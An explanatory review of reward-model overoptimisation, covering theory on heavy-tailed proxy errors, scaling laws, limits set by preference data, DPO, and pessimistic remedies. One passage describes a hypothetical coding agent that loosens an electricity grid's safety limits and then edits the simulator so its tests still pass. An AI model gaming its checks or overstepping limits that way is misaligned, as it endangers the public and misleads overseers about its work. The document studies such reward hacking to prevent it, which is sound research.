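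Theorem 5 gives a similar result without using KL divergence, for an optimiser that accepts every response that scores above a threshold. It assumes that V and X are independent, that X has a slightly stronger form of heavy tail, and that V has a much lighter tail than X. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the accepted responses returns to that of the reference policy. This happens because outstanding responses are much rarer than enormous errors, so an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error on an ordinary response. If V is normal with unit variance and X is the error from the example, the average true reward is about 1.3 at a threshold of 3, 0.3 at 10 and 0.03 at 100. So a heavy-tailed error can make the true reward rise and then fall as the threshold increases, even if the error is unrelated to quality.

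Theorem 6 covers the opposite case. If the probability of an error falls by an ever larger factor with each increase of 1 in its size, as with a normal distribution, the average true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues note that this result generalises a consequence of an identity in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. An exponential tail lies between the two cases. If the error X is exponential with an average of 1 and the true reward V is normal with unit variance, the average true reward levels off at 1 as the threshold rises.

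### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one, Starling, to score 16,000 texts from the language model Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on the Llama texts and the smaller model's scores on random tokens were close to normally distributed. One outlier made Starling's scores on random tokens harder to classify.

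Random samples rarely contain extreme values, so the researchers also used a search algorithm to look for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, but Llama's log-probability of producing it was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The policies in Theorem 1 require large rewards that are far less improbable.

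This is limited evidence that the errors are light-tailed. The tests measured U, not X, and a light-tailed U only suggests a light-tailed X. A sample of 30,000 would also have a 97% chance of missing the one-in-a-million bug. The search covered a tiny part of a space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ sequences, and two small models from 2024 or earlier may not represent later ones. Strictly speaking, no model with a finite input length can have a heavy-tailed reward, because its score has a maximum. In practice, though, it matters whether rewards look heavy-tailed over the range an optimiser can reach.

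### When the worst responses have the largest errors

Theorems 4 to 6 assume that error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge seems false in practice. They also show that a natural weaker assumption, that error averages zero at every level of quality, is not enough.

In their example, the true reward V has a standard normal distribution. The proxy equals V except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it adds a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. A response can score at least 6 because V is that high, which happens about once in a billion draws, or because V is between −1 and 1 and the error is large and positive, which happens about once in 800. The average true reward is 0.74 among responses that score at least 1, but only 0.34 among those that score at least 3.

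The limit for very high thresholds is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best of the ordinary responses need the least error in their favour to reach the threshold. Their conclusion still holds, since a normally distributed error with the same variance for every response would let the true reward grow without bound.

They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found overoptimisation even though reward models appear light-tailed. A policy optimised towards large errors may produce features that people dislike, so larger errors come with lower quality.

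Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three responses. The true reward is the probability that a response is acceptable. The proxy gives it a weight of 0.6 and gives the remaining 0.4 to a superficial feature:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% |
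| True reward | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Superficial feature | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Proxy reward | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The proxy correctly prefers Response 1 to Response 2, which is the only choice that usually matters. Under the reference policy, its correlation with the true reward is 0.88. But it scores the worst response highest by a margin of 0.02. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives these results:

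| Penalty τ | Share of Response 3 | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Training first replaces Response 2 with Response 1, which is a real improvement. Once Response 2 has almost disappeared, the only way to raise the proxy reward is to replace Response 1 with Response 3. Best-of-N follows the same pattern as N increases. Its true reward peaks at 0.84 when N = 4 and falls below the starting level at N = 19.

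The correlation under the reference policy predicts only how the true reward changes at first. As 1/τ increases from zero, the true reward initially grows at a rate equal to the covariance between the two rewards under the reference policy. Response 3 is too rare to affect that covariance much, but the optimised policy converges to it as 1/τ grows because it has the highest proxy score. A small change to the proxy would change this outcome. If the weight on the true reward were 0.62 instead of 0.6, Response 1 would score highest, and the true reward would approach 0.9.

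A proxy that is wrong about a single outcome can therefore lead every sufficiently strong optimiser to the worst outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves this in general for a finite set of outcomes with values between 0 and 1, provided that people value no outcome at exactly 1.

Their example is a railway junction with two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a collision. A proxy that matches the first three values but gives the collision a value of 1 is correct for 75% of the settings, yet maximising it causes the collision. With 20 such switches there are about a million settings, so a proxy could be correct for 99.9999% of them and still cause a collision when maximised.

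The theorem doesn't show that such a proxy is likely. If the proxy's one mistake were to give a random score to a randomly chosen setting, it would often do no harm. A claim about typical proxies needs assumptions about how people specify rewards and what an optimiser can reach.

### Conditions for catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy make such assumptions in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, a designer fixes a proxy that scores outcomes before the agent learns how its environment works. Once it has learned this, the agent finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain for that policy to be safe.

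They compare the result with two reference levels. The first is the expected true reward of the best policy someone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or people's preferences. The second is the expected true reward when a highly capable agent maximises a goal unrelated to those preferences. They assume the second is much lower than the first, and call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two.

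A humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained network falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of its camera images would rearrange its surroundings to produce whatever images score highest. Most random policies lead to a few ordinary outcomes. In this model, the danger comes from competence, because a capable agent can choose from a vast number of extraordinary outcomes, few of which are good for people.

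Theorem 1 also assumes that each outcome's true reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, and that knowing which outcomes are possible reveals nothing about which are good. Let s be the safety threshold and b the second reference level plus half the standard deviation of the reward there. Let p be the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, using the outcome for which this is highest. A safe proxy then needs at least

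(1/p) × [s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the true reward.

The bracketed term reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. With s = 0.5 and b = 0.001, it equals about 4 bits. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the designer would have to identify about a million safe outcomes to expect one of them to be possible. The proxy then needs at least 4 million bits. A judge's choice between two responses supplies at most one bit, so a designer using only comparisons would need at least 4 million of them.

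Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both actions after discovering them, but could not list every loophole in advance.

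Their Theorem 3 shows why a weaker optimiser can do better. The agent starts with a uniform mixture of the best uninformed policies and maximises λ times the proxy return minus the KL divergence from that mixture. At λ = 0, the agent's value equals the first reference level. Raising λ slightly from zero changes the true return in proportion to the covariance between the true and proxy returns, as in Gans's example. If the starting policies sometimes differ in true return, even a tiny amount of information is enough to build a proxy with positive covariance, so some λ above zero improves on the starting mixture.

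Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. The law guarantees that some amount of optimisation helps, but not that the improvement is large or that the designer can find the right λ. It also applies only to a well-chosen proxy, not to every proxy with the same amount of information.

### How realistic are these conditions?

The assumption that outcomes have independent rewards matters most. Under this assumption, learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other, even one that differs by a single pixel. Real reward models share features across outcomes, which is how T-REX could correctly score an empty Space Invaders screen that no demonstrator had reached.

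Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 2 allows some generalisation by grouping outcomes. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. When the results of the agent's actions are certain, p is now the probability that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. They argue that this generalisation hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

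That need not be true of broad groups. Suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being possible. The chance that at least one is possible is about 63%, so the factor 1/p is about 1.6 for the group, compared with 1,000 for a single outcome. For real systems, the size of this factor depends on how broadly a reward model generalises correctly, which the theorem takes as given.

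The estimate for the coding agent is also uncertain. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a full description of an outcome is. If one outcome in 1,000 were safe, about 10 bits would be enough to identify a safe one. Terabytes would be necessary only if safe outcomes were extremely rare.

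The safety of random behaviour is an assumption too, and it fails where ordinary mistakes are dangerous. An untrained network that controls a robot on an empty floor may do very little, but one that controls a car on a motorway could kill someone. In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge that random actions can be very harmful in some environments. They also say that the unrelated-goal reference level in an early version of their first paper is problematic because it depends on what an agent with such a goal would achieve, which is not obvious.

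Their new definition measures performance between two levels. The upper level is the value if nobody deploys the agent, and the lower is the value of a very simple sequence of states unrelated to people's preferences, such as a Minecraft world filled with random blocks. In a small grid world, these levels are about 7.8 and 0, so a policy worth 3.9 has undone half of the benefit. This avoids treating a slightly disappointing agent as a catastrophe. It also differs from the definition by Cross and colleagues, who use "catastrophic" without a qualifier only for the worst possible outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that the main concern is an agent that does great damage as a side effect, which would usually be less bad than deliberate malice. The new paper does not give a new proof of the earlier theorem.

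The theorem applies only if the proxy stays fixed. Designers can correct it as they watch the agent, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The environment also contains evidence about preferences, because people have shaped much of it to suit themselves. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on updating the proxy in these ways, although repeated retraining did not fix Tien and colleagues' policies.

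## How true reward changes with optimisation and with the amount of data

Whether stronger optimisation raises or lowers the true reward depends on the proxy's errors. Nobody can list those errors in advance for a real reward model, so researchers measure how the true reward changes instead. They first measured how it changes with optimisation strength, and only recently found a rule for how it changes with the amount of preference data.

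### Measuring the curve with a gold model

The first extensive measurements appeared in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Measuring the curve with human judges would have taken a huge number of judgements, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and they always labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They generated 100,000 comparisons this way and kept 10% for testing.

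They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-N chose these answers:

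| N | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy wrongly scored the tornado above the sponge, and the gold score fell as a result. The gold model also made a mistake, scoring the pothole above the sponge. Experiments of this kind measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so they cannot detect errors that both models share or cases where the gold model departs from what people want. The gold score also fluctuates for a single prompt, and only the average over many prompts gives a smooth curve.

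### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues describe the average gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root is a natural scale because a small change to a policy affects the reward in proportion to the change's size, but the divergence in proportion to its square. For example, raising the mean of a normal distribution with unit variance by 1 requires a divergence of at least 0.5 nats, and raising it by 2 requires at least 2 nats.

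The researchers tried several formulas and kept the ones that fitted best:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are positive numbers that depend on the proxy and differ between the two optimisers. In both formulas, α measures the initial improvement and β measures how quickly it fades and reverses.

The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

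d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β × exp(α/β − 1).

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-N. The gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats and takes about 150 draws. It returns to its starting level at d = 4, or 16 nats. In general, best-of-N loses its whole gain at four times the divergence of the peak. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, this happens at e² times the divergence of the peak, or about 7.4 times.

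The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small d, because its slope tends to infinity as d approaches zero. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the resulting curve made much worse predictions at large d. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score.

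If the proxy's only flaw were independent, normally distributed error, the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the β term to the proxy having to extrapolate, because optimisation leads to responses unlike those in its training data. This explanation fits their finding that β falls smoothly as the proxy gets larger, but they did not test it separately.

### What moves the peak

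For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, so only β changed with proxy size. When α is constant, a smaller β makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger d. If α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79.

Policy size mattered much less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both. This is mildly reassuring, because a more capable policy might have exploited the proxy's errors sooner. But the researchers compared only two sizes, and they caution that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

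Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Reinforcement learning takes more divergence than best-of-N to produce the same change in reward, during both improvement and overoptimisation. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the gold or proxy reward, while others change the reward a great deal with little divergence. A safe divergence for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

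The amount of preference data had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Above that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, and larger proxies usually improved faster. But α and β did not follow a clear formula as the data grew.

Adding new comparisons lowered the proxies' test loss more than repeating the same ones. Proxies trained once on 2,000 comparisons had a test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 only lowered the loss to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

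### A limit set by the number of comparisons

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula for the effect of data. They model optimisation as choosing from a large pool of responses. The true reward of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any prompt, each response in the pool has probability p of being a possible answer.

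Someone chooses M pairs of responses to compare, without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up. The reference policy ignores reward when it picks an answer, so its average reward is μ. A new policy can use the results of the comparisons, but its average KL divergence from the reference policy must not exceed K. Its gain is the amount by which its average true reward exceeds μ. Aouad and colleagues prove that

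gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

This holds for any method that uses the comparisons, including those that train no proxy. The proof derives one limit from K and another from M, and the smaller limit applies.

**The limit from K.** Take any score f. The ideal policy for reinforcement learning with τ = 1 maximises the average of f minus the KL divergence, and the maximum equals the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the reference policy. No policy can exceed it, so

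average f under the new policy ≤ K + log(average of exp(f) under the reference policy).

Now let f = t(R − μ), where R is the true reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Under the reference policy, R is normally distributed, so the average of exp(f) is exp(t²σ²/2). Substituting this and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A perfect proxy comes close to this bound. For example, best-of-100 has a divergence of about 3.6 nats, which limits the gain to 2.69σ, and with a perfect proxy it gains 2.51σ.

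The number of comparisons, M, limits how much optimisation can increase true reward. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ and choosing it gives no gain on average. The gain can come only from compared responses that are possible answers to the prompt. At best, a policy would know the exact rewards of all these responses and choose the one with the highest, or choose an unknown response if they were all below μ.

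Let Z be the gain of that policy. For any positive t, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over the usable responses. There are at most 2pM of these on average, so

average of exp(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM × exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2).

The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. Taking logarithms and dividing by t therefore gives

average Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

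This has the same form as the limit from K, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the smallest value is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The second limit grows extremely slowly:

| Comparisons M | Limit if p = 1 | Limit if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.77σ | 1.26σ |
| 30,000 | 4.69σ | 2.87σ |
| 300,000 | 5.16σ | 3.58σ |
| 3,000,000 | 5.59σ | 4.17σ |

If every response is a possible answer to every prompt, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises the limit by only 8%. The gain is small because the number of comparisons restricts the size of the group, and the best of a group of normal draws improves slowly as the group grows.

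Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-designed dataset can reach the limit up to a constant factor. The dataset compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, or 774 responses when M = 300,000. Error-free comparisons reveal the complete order of the responses, and if p = 1, choosing the best one gains about 3.2σ on average.

Part of the gap between 3.2σ and 5.16σ arises because the theory fixes all the pairs in advance. A knockout tournament, in which winners are compared with other winners, could find the best of 300,001 responses with 300,000 error-free comparisons. The true reward of that response would be about 4.6σ.

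If labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula instead of being error-free, the upper limit stays the same. The full set of pairs still works, because ranking each response by its share of wins averages out the noise once there are enough responses. The guaranteed gain also depends on the size of the noise relative to σ.

### Setting the divergence

The two limits are equal when K = log(1 + 2pM), so Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in proportion to log(pM). A smaller K gives less improvement than the data could support, and a larger K risks overoptimisation.

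The rule is more useful for adjusting K as the dataset grows than for choosing its initial value. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the upper limit is 13.3 nats, but the design that compares every pair needs only about 6.7. In best-of-N, these values correspond to 1.6 million draws and about 2,100. The right value also depends on p, which a developer can't observe directly. A developer could find the best K by experiment at one dataset size, then add roughly 1.2 to 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in data.

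The theorem doesn't explain why too large a K lowers true reward. In the proof that the limit is achievable, the proxy score of each response is its expected true reward given the data. A response that never appeared in a comparison scores μ, so optimisation doesn't favour it over a response that did well in comparisons. With this proxy, raising K beyond the useful amount adds divergence with no benefit, but it never lowers the expected true reward. A trained neural network can give an unfamiliar response a very high score, and the theory doesn't model this error.

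### How well the formula fits

The researchers tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model with 4 billion parameters wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers divided each prompt's responses into 300 pairs. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. For testing, the same language model wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

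For each proxy, they tried many values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score. They then fitted the curve a + b√(log M) to ten of these peaks. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks (R²), compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. With error-free labels, the √(log M) curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation for all three proxy sizes.

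The result also held when the researchers replaced best-of-N with the ideal solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which they approximated by reweighting the same 8,192 responses. With Bradley-Terry noise, which changed 33.6% of the labels, the formula still explained about 95–96% of the variation for the two smaller proxies. Gold scores were not normally distributed on four test prompts that the researchers examined, so the fit does not depend on exactly normal scores.

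These results are strong evidence that returns diminish, but weaker evidence for the square root. Over this range of M, √(log M) is almost a linear function of log M, with a straight line explaining 99.8% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M explained 99.0% of the variation with error-free labels and did slightly better than the square root with noisy ones. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with error-free labels. All four candidate curves grow without limit, so the comparison did not include a curve that levels off once the proxy has learned all it can.

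The researchers fitted the curve to the heights of the peaks, which they found by looking at the gold score. A developer who has only the proxy cannot find the peak this way. The researchers did not fit a similar curve to the divergence at which the peak occurs, so the rule for setting K rests mainly on the theory.

### What the independence assumption leaves out

The limit from K would hold even if the rewards of different responses were related, but the limit from M would not, because its proof assumes that a response outside the comparisons has an expected reward of μ. In this theory, a policy can therefore exceed the average reward in the data by choosing the best of many known responses, but it cannot infer which responses outside the comparisons are good.

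Taken literally, this assumption predicts no gain in the experiment, because the test prompts were new and none of the responses to them had appeared in a comparison. But the proxies raised the gold score, so they must have learned something from the other prompts that carried over.

In the theory, p has to represent this kind of learning. Aouad and colleagues describe it as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise from one prompt to another, but they do not estimate it. The experiment suggests p would have to be small. Best-of-8,192 has a divergence of about 8 nats. At that divergence, if p = 1, the limit from M exceeds the limit from K after about 1,500 comparisons. For M to set the limit up to 300,000 comparisons, p would have to be below about 1 in 200.

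When responses share features, the limit from M can fail. Suppose the true reward depends only on length, lengths are normally distributed, and the only unknown is whether people prefer longer or shorter answers. One error-free comparison shows which they prefer, so the policy can rank every possible response correctly, and best-of-100 gains 2.51σ. With M = 1 and p = 1, the formula gives a limit of only 1.48σ. The analysis of shared features by Zhu and colleagues would suggest that real reward models lie somewhere between this case and complete independence.

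The good fit therefore shows only that, in this setting, each additional batch of data improved the choice among new responses by less than the one before. It does not show that reward models fail to extrapolate, or that their gains come from remembering the best of the compared responses. This slowdown could also arise if a proxy learned the most common features of good answers early and the rarer ones later.

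The experiment also tested only a mild form of extrapolation. The test prompts were new, but the same language model wrote the training and test responses, and both optimisers could only choose among responses it had already written. Aouad and colleagues leave to future work tests with human preferences and with policy training, which can reach much rarer responses.

The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the greater variety of prompts rather than the larger number of comparisons. The results don't show whether 300,000 comparisons would be more useful if they covered 100,000 prompts with three comparisons each.

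### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy directly to comparisons, relies on the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, where π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ). Solving this for the reward gives

r(y) = τ × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant for each prompt.

DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The policy therefore serves as its own reward model. To predict that a judge will prefer A to B 73% of the time, it has to raise the probability of A relative to B by a factor of exp(1/τ). That factor is about 2.7 when τ = 1 and about 22,000 when τ = 0.1.

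Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation still occurs when there is no separate proxy to exploit. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries, using seven values of τ. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They used GPT-4 to judge how often each model's summaries beat those in the dataset.

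For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence increased. When τ was small, most models did best after training on only a quarter of the data, and further training made them worse. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant. IPO was the least affected. Its loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

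Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But their formula for best-of-N, a quadratic curve in d, fitted about equally well. The data are therefore clearer evidence for the rise and fall than for either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses that the comparisons do not cover. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference policy gives the first two the same probability. The data contain two comparisons, one in which the first response beats the second and one in which it loses to it. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of those two responses:

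| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | DPO loss per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.69 |
| Policy B | 1% | 1% | 98% | 0.69 |

The two policies fit the data equally well, although Policy B nearly always gives a response that nobody has judged. In practice, DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses, which makes other responses more likely because probabilities must add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues reproduced this with a small network that learned to choose paths through a tree. After training on a single comparison, all three methods gave substantial probability to paths that were not in the data.

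Some of this movement is useful, since the win rate at first rose while the preferred responses became less likely. But the usual training statistics do not show when it stops being useful. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy at predicting preferences was clearly related to the win rate. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that the loss on held-out comparisons is an unreliable guide to when to stop.

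In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) later found the same pattern with a newer language model of 3 billion parameters, using a gold reward model as the judge. They trained the language model with DPO and several variants designed to prevent overoptimisation. With τ = 0.01, most of these methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined.

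They argue that the DPO loss approximates a KL penalty only while the policy is close to the reference policy. The recorded responses come from the reference policy, so they become less informative about the new policy as it moves away. To correct for this, Nguyen and colleagues weighted each comparison by how much more or less likely its responses had become under the new policy, and capped the weights. As the recorded responses became less likely, their weights shrank and training slowed. The policy settled at a divergence of about 30 nats without a decline in its win rate, which supports their explanation.

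Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback*, varied both the divergence and the amount of data. They trained a model that simulates the movements of up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. To obtain comparisons without human judges, they ranked the model's simulations by how closely each matched recorded traffic. With an average of one comparison for every two traffic scenes, training moved the model away from its starting point and made its simulations less realistic. With more comparisons per scene, the same divergence produced more realistic simulations, and 16 per scene raised the realism score from 0.721 to 0.739. Even with more data, the score eventually fell as the divergence grew.

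## Restraining the optimiser

Developers can often prevent overoptimisation without collecting more data, by changing what the optimiser maximises or limiting how far it can move. Most of these methods are forms of pessimism, which means choosing what scores well after subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. They differ mainly in how they estimate that uncertainty.

### Choosing by a lower confidence bound

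The most direct deduction is a margin of error. Zhu and colleagues show why it can matter with their four-action problem. Each action's reward is a weighted sum of two features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. Of the n comparisons in the data, one is between Actions 2 and 3, and the rest are between Actions 1 and 2.

The many comparisons between Actions 1 and 2 determine the second weight accurately. The first weight depends on a single answer, and under the Bradley-Terry formula there is a 27% chance that the judge wrongly prefers Action 2 to Action 3. Fitting the reward then makes the first weight as large as the problem allows, which is about 1.36. The lower bounds here use n = 10,000:

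| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted reward | Deduction | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 3.00 | −1.54 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 3.00 | −1.64 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

A policy that maximises the fitted reward takes Action 1 and loses 1.0 compared with the best action. More comparisons between Actions 1 and 2 don't help, so the expected loss stays near 0.27 × 1.0 = 0.27 for any large n.

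The deduction is the typical error on the compared pairs, here set to 3/√n, times the multiplier √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x) from the analysis of feature coverage. For Action 4 the multiplier is about 1, so the deduction shrinks as n grows. For Action 1 the multiplier is about √n, because only one of the n comparisons varied the first feature, so the deduction stays at 3 however large n becomes. The pessimistic policy correctly takes Action 4 unless there are fewer than 900 comparisons, in which case it takes Action 3 and loses 0.1.

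The general guarantee follows from the three gaps used earlier to bound the loss of an exact maximiser. If the lower bound is valid, it never overestimates the policy the optimiser finds, so that gap disappears. This leaves only the amount by which the lower bound underestimates the best policy, which is at most twice the deduction for that policy. The data therefore need to cover only the best policy's features, a condition that Jiang and Xie call single-policy coverage.

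Pessimism protects against a bad surprise, but it also rules out good behaviour that the data do not cover, as the same example shows. If the first weight is +1 instead of −1, Action 1 has a true reward of 1.1 and is the best choice. The single comparison now favours Action 2 with probability 73%, and the plain maximiser then correctly takes Action 1. The pessimistic policy still takes Action 4 and always loses 1.0. If +1 and −1 are equally likely, the plain maximiser loses 0.27 on average and the pessimistic policy loses 0.5.

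This calculation requires fixed features and a reliable margin of error. For a reward model whose features change during training, Zhu and colleagues prove only a weaker bound, which does not shrink to zero as the amount of data grows. They suggest that developers can approximate pessimism by keeping the policy close to its starting point.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty restrains the optimiser by using distance from the reference policy as a rough measure of uncertainty. In OpenAI's experiments, the penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping training early did.

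*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains geometrically why stopping early can help. It represents each policy as a list of numbers, one for each pair of state and action. Each number is the discounted frequency with which the policy takes that action in that state. The possible lists form a solid shape with flat faces, whose corners represent policies that never randomise. Each reward function defines a direction, and maximising the reward means going as far as possible in that direction without leaving the shape.

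With one state and three actions, the shape is a triangle. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 3, 0 and 2, while the proxy gives them 2, 0 and 3. The two directions are 38° apart. An optimiser that starts with equal probabilities and always takes the steepest route up the proxy passes through these points:

| Position | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
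| Edge of the triangle | 40% | 0% | 60% | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| Proxy's maximum | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 2.00 |

Each step raises both the proxy and the true reward until the policy reaches the edge, where B's probability is zero. After that, the proxy can rise further only by moving probability from A to C, which lowers the true reward.

The angles also give a safe stopping rule. If the proxy and true directions are at most θ apart, any step within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction raises the true reward. Here the limit is 52°, and the step along the edge is at 71° to the proxy's direction, so the optimiser should stop when it reaches the edge, at a true reward of 2.4. But a developer who cannot observe the true reward may have no way to know θ. The rule can also stop the optimiser too soon. If the proxy had been exactly right, stopping at the edge would have given up 0.4 of reward.

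The proxy's own score is a poor substitute for the angle. Dai and colleagues tested a method that finds a ceiling for the proxy reward by experiment and holds the policy near it. The gold score kept changing while the proxy score stayed close to the ceiling.

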